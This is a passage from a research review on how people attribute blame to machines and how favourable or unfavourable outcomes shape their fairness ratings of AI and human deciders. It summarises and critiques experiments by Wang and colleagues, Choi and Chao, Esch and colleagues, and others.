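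The result doesn't prove that people were protecting their self-image, either. Telling a teammate they're doing a bad job is unfriendly even when it's true, so an onlooker might have rated Pepper just as low. Van der Hoorn and colleagues noticed that nearly everyone Pepper blamed reacted with indignation, while a few people said "awww" or otherwise showed pity when it blamed itself. Sympathy for the self-critical robot may account for some of the difference. As with Groom and colleagues' robot, only a condition without any blame could separate the effect of sympathy from that of indignation.

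### Blaming the machine for a poor result

People can also protect their self-image through self-serving attribution. Serenko and Cocosila (2004), in *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, give the example of students who credit their ability when they pass and blame an unfair test or poor teaching when they fail. They note that this makes people feel better about themselves and can impress others. Someone alone with a computer has less reason to try to impress others but still has self-esteem to protect.

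People show this bias only if they assign the machine more responsibility for failure than for success, so an experiment must include both. Someone who blames a navigation app for getting them lost may think the app does most of the navigating, in which case they should also give it most of the credit when they arrive.

The first studies suggest that people are fairer to a computer when they feel some closeness to it. In *Are Computers Scapegoats?* (1998), Moon and Nass found that people were less inclined to blame a computer for failure, and more inclined to credit it with success, when its personality resembled their own. Moon's *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003) found that disclosing personal information to a computer also made people less biased against it.

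Serenko and Cocosila looked for the bias in users of the animated assistants in Microsoft Office and didn't find it. They asked 30 students to read four short scenarios in which an assistant helped or failed to help someone, and to say what had caused the outcome. They conclude that people blame themselves when they call up the assistant and still can't find what they need, but blame the assistant when it offers unsuitable advice unprompted. That would be a sensible way to assign responsibility, but the differences were small and not statistically significant, so the conclusion is at best a hypothesis.

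A larger experiment gives the hypothesis some support. Serenko (2007), in *Are interface agents scapegoats?*, studied 202 Office users and again found that they didn't consistently take credit for success and blame the assistant for failure. As the assistant became more autonomous, they gave it more of the blame for failure and more of the credit for success. They seem to have held the assistant responsible for what it controlled, since self-protection doesn't explain why they gave it more credit. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* describes an earlier experiment on a cooperative manufacturing task, in which people blamed a more autonomous robot more and themselves less. This could reflect either self-protection or a reasonable view of who was in charge.

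Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, also expected people to blame their technology for failure. They sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a smartphone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. Afterward, they told the students that they had come either first or 68th out of 74, regardless of how they had done. The reported ranking had no significant effect on how much responsibility the students assigned to the app (p = 0.15) or to themselves (p = 0.06), although it affected how pleased and satisfied they were.

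Jia and colleagues did find a difference between more and less sociable students. The less sociable ones took more credit when they won than when they lost, as the self-serving bias predicts. But they also assigned less responsibility to the app when they lost, which is the opposite of blaming it. Highly sociable students assigned a good deal of responsibility to both themselves and the app, whatever the result. However, the sample was very small, and the questions weren't really about blame. Jia and colleagues measured the app's responsibility by asking whether it had "deliberately acted in the given way", and the participant's by asking whether they had felt in control of the game. A person could easily blame an app for sending them the wrong way without thinking it did so deliberately.

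Outside the laboratory, many people blame themselves when a machine doesn't work. Newswise's *Stupid Computer or Stupid Me?* (2000) describes a survey of 600 people about machines that don't work, such as video recorders and new computers. 71% blamed themselves and 24% blamed the machine, with older people more likely to blame themselves. The researchers didn't ask who deserved the credit when a machine worked, so the survey can't measure the bias directly. But it shows that people don't always blame a machine when they could, at least when they find it unfamiliar and doubt their own skill.

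The robot experiment by You and colleagues is the main exception among the later studies, since participants both took credit for a good evaluation and blamed the robot after a bad one. It was also the only one of these studies in which the machine itself evaluated the participant. Criticism from a machine may provoke people to blame it more than they would blame an app that doesn't judge them. Alternatively, people may blame a machine more when it taught them. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have a robot teach everyone the same movement, then deliver a bad evaluation either through the robot or on a printed score sheet.

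### The same verdict from a person

Few experimenters have given participants the same verdict from a machine and from a person. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) did so with 40 students in mock job interviews. All the students heard the same recorded questions in a distorted male voice. Half believed that the interviewer was a person whose voice was filtered, and half that it was an artificially intelligent computer program. At the end, the interviewer told them whether they had got the job, which Aharoni and Fridlund had decided in advance.

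Students who were rejected found the interviewer less likeable, less sociable and less expert than those who were accepted did. Whether they thought the interviewer was a person or a computer made no significant difference. Their feelings followed the same pattern. Rejection lowered excitement by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when it came from a supposed person and about 0.6 from a supposed computer. Acceptance raised it by 0.9 and 0.7, respectively.

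Students rejected by the computer tended to rate its intelligence and objectivity lower than students in the other groups did, which hints at derogation specific to computers, but neither difference reached significance (p = 0.086 and p = 0.089). The lower objectivity ratings would be surprising if people see computers as impartial tools. But two borderline results among seven ratings could easily arise by chance. The experiment was also too small to show that people and computers fare equally. Aharoni and Fridlund put its statistical power below 0.3, which means it would miss a real difference more than seven times in ten.

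Students rated the computer and the supposed person equally but treated them differently. During the interview, before they knew the result, they smiled while answering about 13% of the supposed person's questions and 8% of the computer's. They also filled more of their silences for the person, which Aharoni and Fridlund interpret as an effort to make a good impression. Morkes, Kernal and Nass found the same pattern in their 1998 experiment.

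The table lists the experiments above in which a machine judged somebody's performance.

| Study | Machine | Whom it judged | Favourable and unfavourable verdicts? | Human comparison arm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues (1994) | Computer | Itself or another computer | Yes | No |
| Bracken and colleagues | Computer | Participant | Yes | No |
| Mishra | Computer | Participant | Yes | No, only an earlier study |
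| Aharoni and Fridlund | Supposed computer interviewer | Participant | Yes | Yes |
| Groom and colleagues | Robot | Participant, team or itself | No, only blame | No |
| You and colleagues | Robot | Participant | Yes, and neutral | No |
| van der Hoorn and colleagues | Robot | Participant or itself | No, only blame | No |

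## How a favourable outcome shapes judgements of an algorithm's fairness

An applicant who fails a screening test can reject the verdict by calling the decider unfair. This is one of the easier ways to reject it, because the applicant doesn't have to prove that they were good enough. A fairness rating can therefore measure source derogation, provided that the question is about the decider or its method. A low rating of the result may only mean that the applicant thinks they deserved better. Researchers have collected many ratings of both kinds for algorithms, and the systematic review *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (2022) covers 58 studies.

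### Favourable and deserved outcomes

Outcome favourability is how good a decision's result is for the person judging it, whether or not they deserved that result. For example, a student who gets a top mark through a clerical error has a favourable outcome they didn't deserve. Colquitt writes in *Organizational Justice* that hundreds of studies have found that people's perceptions of fairness are distinct from their satisfaction with an outcome.

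A favourable outcome affects how fair people think a decision is. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, cite a survey of 209 litigants in which those who got what they wanted thought the court officials were fairer. But the litigants who won may have had fairer hearings. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning outcomes at random.

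### A qualification awarded at random

Wang and colleagues told 579 MTurk workers that the platform was trying out a new algorithm for awarding its Masters qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. The workers read how the algorithm had been developed, saw a table of its error rates for different groups, and took a quiz to check their understanding. They then predicted whether they would pass and submitted their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could examine their work history. In fact, the researchers randomly chose 292 workers to pass and 287 to fail.

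The error rates also varied at random. Some workers saw rates between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. Others saw large disparities, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, or 0.7% for white people and 14.1% for people in the "other" racial category. The description of the algorithm varied in four further ways:

- whether the organization published details of how the algorithm worked;
- whether an outside company, in-house computer scientists or a mixed in-house team had built it;
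- whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules;
- whether staff reviewed its decisions case by case.

The workers then rated six statements on a seven-point scale. These included whether the process was fair, whether it would lead to great hiring decisions and whether it would make mistakes.

Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points less fair than workers who passed (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Unequal error rates lowered the ratings by only 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). The table shows the ratings these estimates imply for workers who had expected to pass.

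| Result | Equal error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

By these estimates, workers who passed rated a strongly biased algorithm about 0.6 points fairer than workers who failed rated an unbiased one. Wang and colleagues conclude that a favourable outcome outweighs even a description of strong bias against particular groups.

However, that conclusion depends on who built the algorithm. Wang and colleagues' more detailed estimates imply that unequal error rates lowered the rating of an outsourced algorithm by about one point, nearly as much as failing did, but barely affected the rating of an in-house one. The researchers suggest that workers may have trusted an internal team, but not an outside company, to have good reasons for the disparities.

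The comparison also depends on how the researchers presented the bias. Workers could more easily skim a table of percentages than a verdict on themselves. The table also didn't make clear whom the errors hurt, because an algorithm that makes more errors about women could be wrongly passing them.

### Which workers reacted most strongly

None of the four details about the algorithm's development had a significant effect on fairness ratings overall, and none significantly changed the effect of passing or failing. However, when more information about the algorithm was published, unequal error rates lowered fairness ratings by about 0.5 points more. Wang and colleagues suspect that openness leads people to expect more fairness.

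The workers' characteristics mattered more. The gap in fairness ratings between passing and failing was 0.56 points wider for women than for men. It was 1.14 points wider for workers without a bachelor's degree than for those with a postgraduate education, whose ratings barely differed with the outcome. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that education helps people think beyond their own interests. But the most educated group had only 70 workers, and the analysis tested 22 such interactions, of which about one would reach significance by chance. The education result (p < 0.01) is less likely to be a chance finding than the gender result (p < 0.05).

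Workers who knew less about computers rated the algorithm 0.29 points less fair, but the gap in ratings between passing and failing was not significantly different for them. This pattern looks more like general distrust of algorithms than derogation.

### Losing out without being judged

Failing a qualification reflects badly on a person's work, so injured pride could explain the gap. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, found a similar gap when nobody's ability was in question. They showed 929 adults in Germany a supposed AI system that allocated tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Each participant entered their preferences and waited while 40 fictitious people supposedly did the same. Participants got what they wanted in two of the four scenarios and an alternative in the other two.

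Before each result, some participants saw no explanation, some saw a short list of the factors the AI had considered, and others saw a technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everybody's preferences. All participants also rated how much each task was a job for a human or for a machine. The table shows how much their ratings rose when they got what they wanted, and when they saw the task as one standard deviation more mechanical.

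| Rating | Preferred option | More mechanical task |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the result (1–5) | +1.44 | +0.11 |
| Fairness of the procedure (1–5) | +0.83 | +0.09 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | +0.65 | +0.08 |
| Acceptance of the decision (1–5) | +0.69 | +0.13 |
| Intention to use the AI (1–7) | +0.86 | +0.13 |

The largest effect, on ratings of the result's fairness, is the least surprising because those ratings partly concern the result itself. The 0.83-point rise in procedure ratings is closer to derogation, since a person learns very little from getting a garden plot about how the AI chose who would get one.

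Esch and colleagues found strong evidence that the level of explanation affected none of the ratings and didn't reduce the effect of losing out. They had expected a short explanation to work best, especially after an unfavourable result.

When participants saw the task as mechanical, the gap in the perceived fairness of the result was narrower, but the gaps in acceptance and intention to use the AI were wider. The gaps in procedural fairness and trust, the two ratings closest to derogation, didn't depend on the type of task.

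Self-protection explains these results poorly, because the AI hadn't evaluated anyone. The results look more like the dislike of innocent messengers that John and colleagues found. But participants knew that the AI's decisions wouldn't affect them. They also experienced both good and bad results, which may have encouraged them to compare the two. Since neither this experiment nor Wang and colleagues' included a neutral result, the gaps could come as much from gratitude for a good result as from resentment of a bad one.

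### The right to appeal

Research on human authorities suggests that a fair procedure should soften the effect of a bad outcome. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argue that outcomes and procedures should be studied together because the effect of each depends on the other. According to *High procedural fairness*, more than 40 studies have found that the outcome has less influence on people's support for a decision when the procedure is fair. The explanations that Esch and colleagues tested had no such effect, but an explanation, unlike an appeal, doesn't give the losers a way to change the result.

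In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) tested appeals in nine surveys of 384 to 538 MTurk workers each. Respondents read short descriptions of companies' decisions about online advertisements, music suggestions, hiring, insurance claims and video removal, then rated each decision's legitimacy on a slider from −100 to +100. The outcomes were good or bad for somebody else, so respondents had nothing at stake.

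When the description mentioned no safeguards, ratings averaged 33 for decisions with good outcomes and −4 for those with bad outcomes. When the person could appeal to a review board, the averages were 36 and 18. The option to appeal seems to have halved the gap, from 37 points to 18, almost entirely by raising the ratings of decisions with bad outcomes.

This probably overstates the benefit, because the ratings with and without an appeal appear to come from different surveys. In the survey that varied both outcomes and safeguards, offering an appeal raised ratings by about 8 points compared with just telling people that a computer program had made the decision. Even if the appeal had raised ratings only after bad outcomes, it would have raised those ratings by about 17 points, not 22. The appeal did more than the other safeguards in that survey. An annual audit raised ratings by 3 points,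 a professional overseer made no real difference and an impact assessment lowered them by 5.

Martin and Waldman also found that bias can outweigh a good outcome. When the company had based its decision partly on race, the average rating for good outcomes fell from 33 to −34, well below the −4 for bad outcomes with no mention of race. This is the reverse of Wang and colleagues' result, which therefore can't be a general rule about how people weigh outcomes against bias. The results may differ because people are less forgiving of bias when they don't benefit from the decision themselves, or because using race is more obviously wrong than having unequal error rates.

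### A bad result as evidence of error

An unfavourable result can also be evidence that an algorithm makes mistakes, as in the earlier example of the essay writer. An MTurk worker with an excellent record who fails the qualification has some reason to think the algorithm makes mistakes. One of the statements Wang and colleagues used to measure fairness was that the process would make mistakes, and even an impartial worker should agree with it more after such a failure.

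Some of Martin and Waldman's results fit this explanation well. A bad outcome lowered the average rating from 50 to −9 for advertisements and music, but only from 23 to −3 for hiring and insurance. If respondents were reacting to the harm done, hiring and insurance should have shown the larger drop, because those decisions are more important. But a bad music suggestion was one totally unlike the songs the user enjoys, which is by definition a mistake, while a company may have good reasons for turning down an applicant. Martin and Waldman similarly suggest that people expect trivial decisions to be easy to get right.

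Updating explains Wang and colleagues' results less well, because the workers had seen the algorithm's error rates. Suppose a worker is 80% sure that they deserve to pass, and believes that the algorithm is wrong about 6.4% of the time, whether people deserve to pass or not. The probability that they deserve to pass and fail anyway is 0.8 × 0.064 ≈ 0.051. The probability that they deserve to fail and do so is 0.2 × 0.936 ≈ 0.187. After failing, they should therefore think there is only a 21% chance that they deserved to pass:

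0.051 / (0.051 + 0.187) ≈ 0.21

A worker who believed the table should mostly have thought less of their own record, and would have had little reason to rate the algorithm a full point less fair. But workers may not have believed the table, especially after a result that seemed wrong to them.

The workers who expected to fail provide a more direct test. Among them, those who failed rated the algorithm less fair than those who passed (p = 0.02). If they were simply updating their view of the algorithm, failing should have made them trust it more, because the result matched their expectation.

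Unfortunately, Wang and colleagues asked workers what they expected the algorithm to decide, not what they thought they deserved. One woman over 54 expected to fail because, she wrote, her age and sex put her at a disadvantage. Failing would have confirmed her suspicion that the algorithm was unfair.

### The missing human decider

All three studies found that people judge algorithms partly by their outcomes. But people judge courts by their outcomes too, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Esch and colleagues included a human comparison arm, so their studies can't show whether people treat algorithms differently from humans.

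*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust. People could be rating these decisions lower simply because they are labelled as algorithmic, so the average doesn't establish whether a favourable outcome affects how fair an algorithm seems.

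Wang and colleagues varied whether staff reviewed the algorithm's decisions. The gap in fairness ratings between workers who passed and those who failed was about 0.4 points wider with staff review, just short of statistical significance. This doesn't support the idea that involving people makes a bad result easier to accept, but the workers were still rating a process that relied mainly on an algorithm.

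Martin and Waldman came closer to a direct comparison, because one of their surveys was entirely about human decisions. A bad outcome lowered the perceived legitimacy of those decisions by 12.9 points, compared with 15.2 points in the matching survey about algorithms. The 2.3-point difference is tiny on a 200-point scale, and they didn't test whether it was significant. They also ran the surveys separately, whereas experiments that compare AI with human deciders randomly assign respondents to judge one or the other.

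## Unfavourable decisions made by an AI and by a person

Since 2022, at least three groups of researchers have varied both whether an AI or a person makes a decision and whether the decision is favourable. All three found a narrower derogation gap for the AI, but they disagree about the source of the difference. In one group's experiments, people reacted less negatively to unfavourable decisions when an AI made them, while in another's, people were less pleased with favourable ones.

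### Losing a dispute at work

*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 people. In the first, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over the credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Either an HR manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. The student got both the credit and the offer, or neither. In the second experiment, 421 American MTurk workers imagined a similar dispute with a colleague over a bonus.

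Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair, unbiased and impartial the decider was. These questions are about the decider, not the result, so they can measure source derogation. The table shows the differences that Choi and Chao's estimates imply.

| Difference in fairness rating (points) | Interns' dispute | Bonus dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation gap for the manager | 1.84 | 2.35 |
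| Derogation gap for the AI | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| Source-by-valence interaction | −0.95 | −0.84 |
| AI minus manager, after bad news | +0.72 | +0.53 |
| AI minus manager, after good news | −0.23 | −0.31 |

People also derogated the AI, but only about half as much as they derogated the manager in the interns' dispute and two-thirds as much in the bonus dispute. Both interactions were significant (p = 0.009 and p = 0.004), and each was mostly due to the ratings after unfavourable decisions.

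Choi and Chao start from fairness heuristic theory, which holds that employees form an overall impression of how fair an authority is and use it as a shortcut when deciding how much to cooperate. In their account, people who receive a favourable decision think they deserved it and don't ask much about who made it. Those who receive an unfavourable decision look for signs of bias in whoever made it, and an AI seems less biased to them than a manager does.

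One weakness is that Choi and Chao dropped 66 of the 243 students in the first experiment, for reasons such as failing to remember who had made the decision. The second experiment, from which they dropped far fewer people, had much the same result.

### Dismissal, suspension and extra practice

In the next two experiments, participants imagined working for a transport company and causing a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. The manager or the AI then let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. Choi and Chao ran the first experiment with 248 Americans and the second with 638 people, mostly from Europe and Africa. They preregistered the second, recording their design and analysis plan beforehand.

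They also asked whether participants would accept the decision and still felt committed to the company. A mediation analysis then estimated how much the AI affected these answers indirectly, through its higher fairness ratings. Both samples showed this indirect effect on acceptance and commitment after a dismissal, and the bonus dispute had shown it for acceptance. People who thought the decider was fair were more willing to accept the decision, and more of them thought so when the decider was an AI. Since participants answered all the questions in one sitting, some may have resigned themselves to the decision first and called it fair afterwards.

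The AI had no significant advantage of this kind after a suspension, although three months without work is bad news. In the larger sample, its advantage was even smaller after a suspension than after no penalty. Choi and Chao hadn't expected this and don't try to interpret it. The result fits poorly with a theory in which bad news makes people look for bias, though perhaps someone who has caused a crash by speeding considers a suspension lenient.

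In the fifth experiment, Choi and Chao asked 218 students to click on dots as they appeared on a screen, and said that either an AI or a research assistant would assess their practice round. Every student was then told that their performance was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more practice rounds before the final one.

The students rated the AI as fairer than the research assistant, and those who rated their decider as fairer scored higher in the final round, after allowing for their first score. Choi and Chao take this as a sign that people try harder for a decider they think is fair. But the students rated fairness after the final round, so those who had just done well could easily have looked back more kindly on the extra practice. This indirect effect also doesn't show that students assessed by the AI did better overall.

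### Why an AI seems fairer

The students who clicked on dots also rated how objective and how unemotional the decider was. The AI's unemotionality helped to explain why they thought it fairer, but its objectivity didn't. This is a little surprising, since objectivity is closer in meaning to fairness, but it fits the view of machines as impartial tools, which people resent less because they don't suspect them of ill will. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports two studies in which people consistently judged AI to be driven by reason and humans by emotion. The belief therefore seems to be common, but those studies don't test whether it makes unfavourable decisions easier to accept.

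If people consider an AI fair because they believe it is free of human bias, then telling them about AI bias should make them consider it less fair. Choi and Chao tested this in their last experiment, which they also preregistered. All 1,092 participants imagined losing the bonus dispute. Some were told that the manager had made the decision, and others that an AI had. The rest were also told that an AI had decided, but first read that an algorithm trained on managers' past decisions can learn to copy their biases.

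Choi and Chao report that people rated the AI as significantly fairer than the manager only when they hadn't read about bias. They conclude that the reminder about bias weakened the AI's halo. Their statistics support this less firmly than it sounds, because each coefficient measures how far one condition is from the average of all three, not from the manager. The AI was 0.14 points above that average and the AI with the reminder was 0.01 points above it, so the manager was about 0.15 points below it.

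The AI therefore scored better than the manager by about 0.29 points without the reminder and 0.16 points with it. The reminder may have roughly halved the advantage, but the two AI conditions differ by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance given the standard errors Choi and Chao report. Chao and Choi later told business readers that people who had read the reminder reacted to bad news the same way whether the AI or the manager had made the decision. That claim is stronger than these figures support.

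The AI's advantage was also smaller in this experiment than in the earlier bonus dispute, where it was 0.53 points. In that dispute, the AI had ten years of data and the manager had ten years of experience, but this time Choi and Chao gave both the same company manuals. Some of the earlier advantage may have come from people assuming that the AI knew more, although the two samples also came from different countries.

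### Good news from an AI

Choi and Chao's accounts of how people respond to favourable decisions have changed. In the conference abstract *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, Choi and Chao (2021) reported that people responded more negatively to a favourable decision from an AI than from a person because the AI seemed less sociable. The 2024 article reports no significant difference in perceived fairness when the decision was favourable. HKUST Business School writes in its summary of the research that who made a favourable decision "did not matter much", and Chao and Choi write that people thought such a decision fair regardless of who had made it.

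The cautious wording is better. After good news, people rated the manager slightly fairer than the AI in both experiments in the table. The combined difference is about 0.28 points, which is not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07). The abstract and the article also don't contradict each other, because they concern different ratings. An employee who wins a bonus can think the AI was perfectly fair and still find the experience colder than hearing the news from a supportive manager.

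In ten studies, reported in *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) found that customers reacted less positively when an algorithm approved them than when a person did. The difference was smaller when they were rejected. Penn Today's *How do customers feel about algorithms* gives a loan application and gold membership as examples, and describes customers as equally unhappy with humans and machines when the answer was no.

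Most of the managers the researchers interviewed and surveyed had predicted the reverse, expecting distinctive derogation. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, they thought customers would mind a rejection more if it came from an algorithm, and wouldn't care whether an algorithm or a person accepted them.

Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explains the results by self-protection. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms*, he says that customers who get bad news blame the decider whether it is a person or an algorithm, but use different strategies to do so. If he is right, customers react equally to rejection by either but make different excuses. They might, for example, accuse a bank clerk of prejudice and an algorithm of ignoring their circumstances. With good news, people would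 find it easier to take an approval as a compliment when it comes from someone who could have said no.

Rotterdam School of Management describes the research as a test of how customers evaluate the company. This measures source derogation less directly than Choi and Chao did, because a customer can think badly of an algorithm but well of the bank, or the reverse.

### Profiting from an unfair decision

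Both sets of experiments leave some doubt about what people thought they deserved. An employee who loses a bonus dispute may call the decider unfair partly out of self-interest and partly because they sincerely believe the decision was wrong. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, addressed this by varying both how fair the decision was and who gained from it. In three experiments, two of them preregistered, 1,880 Americans judged financial decisions by an AI or a person. Depending on the condition, the decision benefited the participant, harmed them or didn't affect them.

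In two of the experiments, participants judged an unfair decision-maker to be fairer and more moral when they themselves had profited from the decision than when someone else had. In the third, they preferred a decision-maker who had been unfair in their favour to one who had been fair at their expense. This is close to pure self-interest, since participants did not have to believe they deserved the money.

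The bias also affected judgements of the AI, but less strongly. Two of the three experiments linked the difference to participants seeing less of a mind in the AI and liking it less. Lack of a mind is similar to the unemotionality that Choi and Chao found, but it seems to have a different effect here, making people less generous to an AI that favours them as well as less hostile to one that doesn't. Someone who receives an undeserved windfall from a person may feel that the person likes them, but is unlikely to feel this about software.

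### When the AI gets it wrong

Some people take bad news no better from an AI than from a person. In *How do people react to AI failure?*, Jones-Jang and Park (2023) had 541 American adults read about one of two bad outcomes. In one, a man with headaches died two weeks after brain surgery. In the other, the participant lost a lawsuit against someone who had stolen their life savings of half a million dollars. The surgeon was either a human doctor or an "AI Robot Doctor", and the jury was either twelve people or an AI.

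Participants rated the outcome as less fair when an AI was responsible than when a person was (2.28 against 2.72 on a five-point scale). Jones-Jang and Park found evidence of two opposing effects. Participants thought the AI had performed less consistently, which lowered its fairness rating by 0.10 points. They also thought it had less control over the result, which raised the rating by 0.03 points. Together, these effects account for only 0.07 of the 0.44-point difference.

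Some of the difference may come from the scenario. The human surgeon was a veteran with a Harvard degree, whereas the robot doctor had no credentials. And since every story ended badly, the experiment can't separate a reaction to failure from a penalty for being labelled a robot. People might well have rated a robot surgeon lower than a human one even if the patient had lived.

Jones-Jang and Park believe that people expect machines to be perfect and are harsher when a machine lets them down. To test this, they asked 599 other Americans to imagine either losing the court case or being turned down for a job. In the scenario, experts had given them either a 97% or a 50% chance of success. At 50%, participants rated the human and the AI about equally. At 97%, they rated the AI as clearly less fair than the human (p = 0.002 for the interaction).

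This fits the explanation only loosely. The experts had forecast the participant's success, not the AI's accuracy, so the 97% measures the candidate's strength. As the earlier example of the essay writer shows, a strong candidate who is turned down has some reason to think the decider made a mistake. This should apply to a human interviewer as much as to an AI, but participants held the surprise against only the AI. Perhaps they assumed that a human interviewer had noticed something about the candidate that the experts had missed.

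These results may differ from Choi and Chao's because people received a different kind of bad news. A man who dies after surgery and a thief who wins in court look like mistakes. When two colleagues quarrel over a bonus, somebody has to lose, and the story gives no reason to think the decider was wrong. People may think of AI as impartial and still judge it harshly when it makes an obvious error.

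People seem to blame an unfair AI less than an unfair person. Zhang (2024) describes experiments in which people were treated unfairly in one game and could then choose to punish unfairness in another. In an experiment with 499 people, 12% of those treated unfairly by an AI chose to punish, compared with 19% of those treated unfairly by a person. In another, with 1,004 people and real consequences for their choices, the figures were 64% and 77%. Zhang attributes the difference to people blaming the AI less, which makes them less eager to see injustice punished. The same reaction could make people less likely to complain about a bad algorithm.

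### A real decision about course topics

The strongest evidence that it doesn't matter whether an AI or a person decides comes from *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026), which studied 329 German university students in 39 courses who needed topics for presentations or projects. The students entered their preferences in an online tool, and the same matching algorithm assigned the topics in every course. In some courses, the lecturer said that an AI would assign the topics and that the lecturer had no say. In others, the lecturer claimed to be assigning them personally, and paused for two or three minutes to make this believable.

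Students then rated the allocation on five-point scales and rated how favourable it had been for them. The table gives their average ratings and two Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the presence and the absence of an effect. Esch and colleagues counted a value below 0.33 as evidence that there is no effect.

| Rating (1–5) | AI | Lecturer | Bayes factor: decider | Bayes factor: decider × favourability |
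|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3.71 | 3.78 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Trust | 3.84 | 4.07 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Satisfaction | 3.54 | 3.47 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Outrage | 2.12 | 1.90 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

How favourable students found their topic was strongly associated with all of these ratings. In 2020, Wang, Harper and Zhu passed or failed workers and found that the outcome was also strongly associated with the workers' ratings. In half the courses, the lecturer also told students that the procedure was fair, but this made no difference either.

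The similar averages for the AI and the lecturer are compatible with Choi and Chao's results. In the bonus dispute, the AI was 0.53 points ahead after bad news and 0.31 points behind after good news, so averaging the two would put it only about 0.11 points ahead. The results differ on the interaction, meaning whether the gap between ratings after good and bad news depends on who decides. For fairness, the Bayes factor of 0.09 means that the classroom data are about eleven times as likely if this gap is the same for the AI and the lecturer as if it differs.

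Two features of the design make this evidence less decisive. Esch and colleagues randomly assigned whole courses to four conditions, so each condition contained only eight to eleven courses. They also measured favourability instead of assigning it. Disliking the procedure may have led some students to call the topic unfavourable, which would strengthen the association between the two.

### Why the experiments disagree

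Choi and Chao think their results differ from those of Yalcin and colleagues because of what people stood to gain or lose. Customers who apply for a loan or a membership hope to gain something, so they pay attention to who approves them, whereas employees in a dispute fear losing a position they already have, so they pay attention to who decides against them. Choi and Chao offer this as an idea for future research and haven't tested it. It also doesn't fit their own scenarios very well, since participants didn't already have either the bonus or the offer to return.

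A simpler explanation may be that the experiments asked people to rate different things. The same interaction can then look like tolerance of an AI's bad news in one experiment and indifference to its good news in the other. Suppose that the gap between ratings after good and bad news is always 0.8 points narrower for an AI than for a person, and that people's general opinion of AI depends on the question. If the question is about impartiality, the AI might be rated 0.4 points higher than the person, averaged over good and bad news. It would then be 0.8 points ahead after bad news and level after good news, which is roughly Choi and Chao's pattern. If the question is about warmth towards a company, the AI might be rated 0.4 points lower on average. It would then be level after bad news and 0.8 points behind after good news, which is the pattern Yalcin and colleagues found.

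This doesn't explain why Esch and colleagues found no interaction. One possible reason is that the decisions in their study were real, whereas most of those in Choi and Chao's were imaginary. People guessing how they would react may rely on general beliefs about AI, such as that it has no emotions, and may rely on them less when they are actually disappointed. But the students who had to click on more dots received a real decision and still thought the AI fairer.

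The news in the classrooms also wasn't very bad, since the algorithm matched students to topics they had asked for and the worst outcome was a dull presentation. In Choi and Chao's car accident experiments, the AI had an advantage after a dismissal but not after a suspension, so that advantage may appear only when people lose a great deal. Esch and colleagues themselves suggest testing much worse outcomes.

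A lecturer who assigns topics from students' lists of preferences also has little opportunity to be biased. A manager settling a dispute between two colleagues may have a favourite, and the loser can easily suspect it. If people think an AI is fairer because it has no favourites, they should think so mainly when a person might have had one. An experimenter could test this by letting the lecturer see the students' names in some courses and only their preferences in others.

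## How the label "AI" changes the reception of feedback

People often rate a text or picture lower when they believe a machine made it, even if it contains no criticism. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, collects examples from earlier research. In one experiment, 565 people liked identical paintings less, and found them less beautiful and meaningful, when they were labeled as made by AI. In another, readers rated news articles higher if they thought a person had written them, even when readers who didn't know the source found the computer's articles more credible.

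This label penalty can't be source derogation, because a painting doesn't evaluate the person looking at it. The penalty will presumably also lower the ratings of an AI that criticizes someone's essay, so experimenters need to subtract it when they measure derogation.

### Subtracting the penalty

The subtraction needs the same four average ratings as the source-by-valence interaction. Write P(valence) for how much lower people rate an AI than a person after identical feedback of a given valence:

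P(valence) = R(human, valence) − R(AI, valence)

Rearranging the earlier formula for the interaction then gives:

I = P(unfavourable) − P(favourable)

The interaction is therefore the penalty on criticism minus the penalty on praise. If people rate an AI's praise 1.0 point lower and its criticism 1.8 points lower, distinctive derogation accounts for 0.8 points of the penalty on criticism.

### Guessing who wrote the feedback

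In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues gave 273 student teachers in Germany one of 30 comments, chosen at random, on a learning goal for a mathematics lesson. The goal contained three mistakes. Experts such as professors and schoolteachers had written ten of the comments, fellow students ten, and ChatGPT-4, a large language model (LLM), ten. The students didn't know who had written their comment. They guessed the source, rated the comment as if it were about their own work, and then rewrote the goal.

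Only 36% of the students who received a comment from the LLM recognized its source, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three sources. The table gives the average ratings on a ten-point scale, first by who wrote the comment and then by who the students thought had written it.

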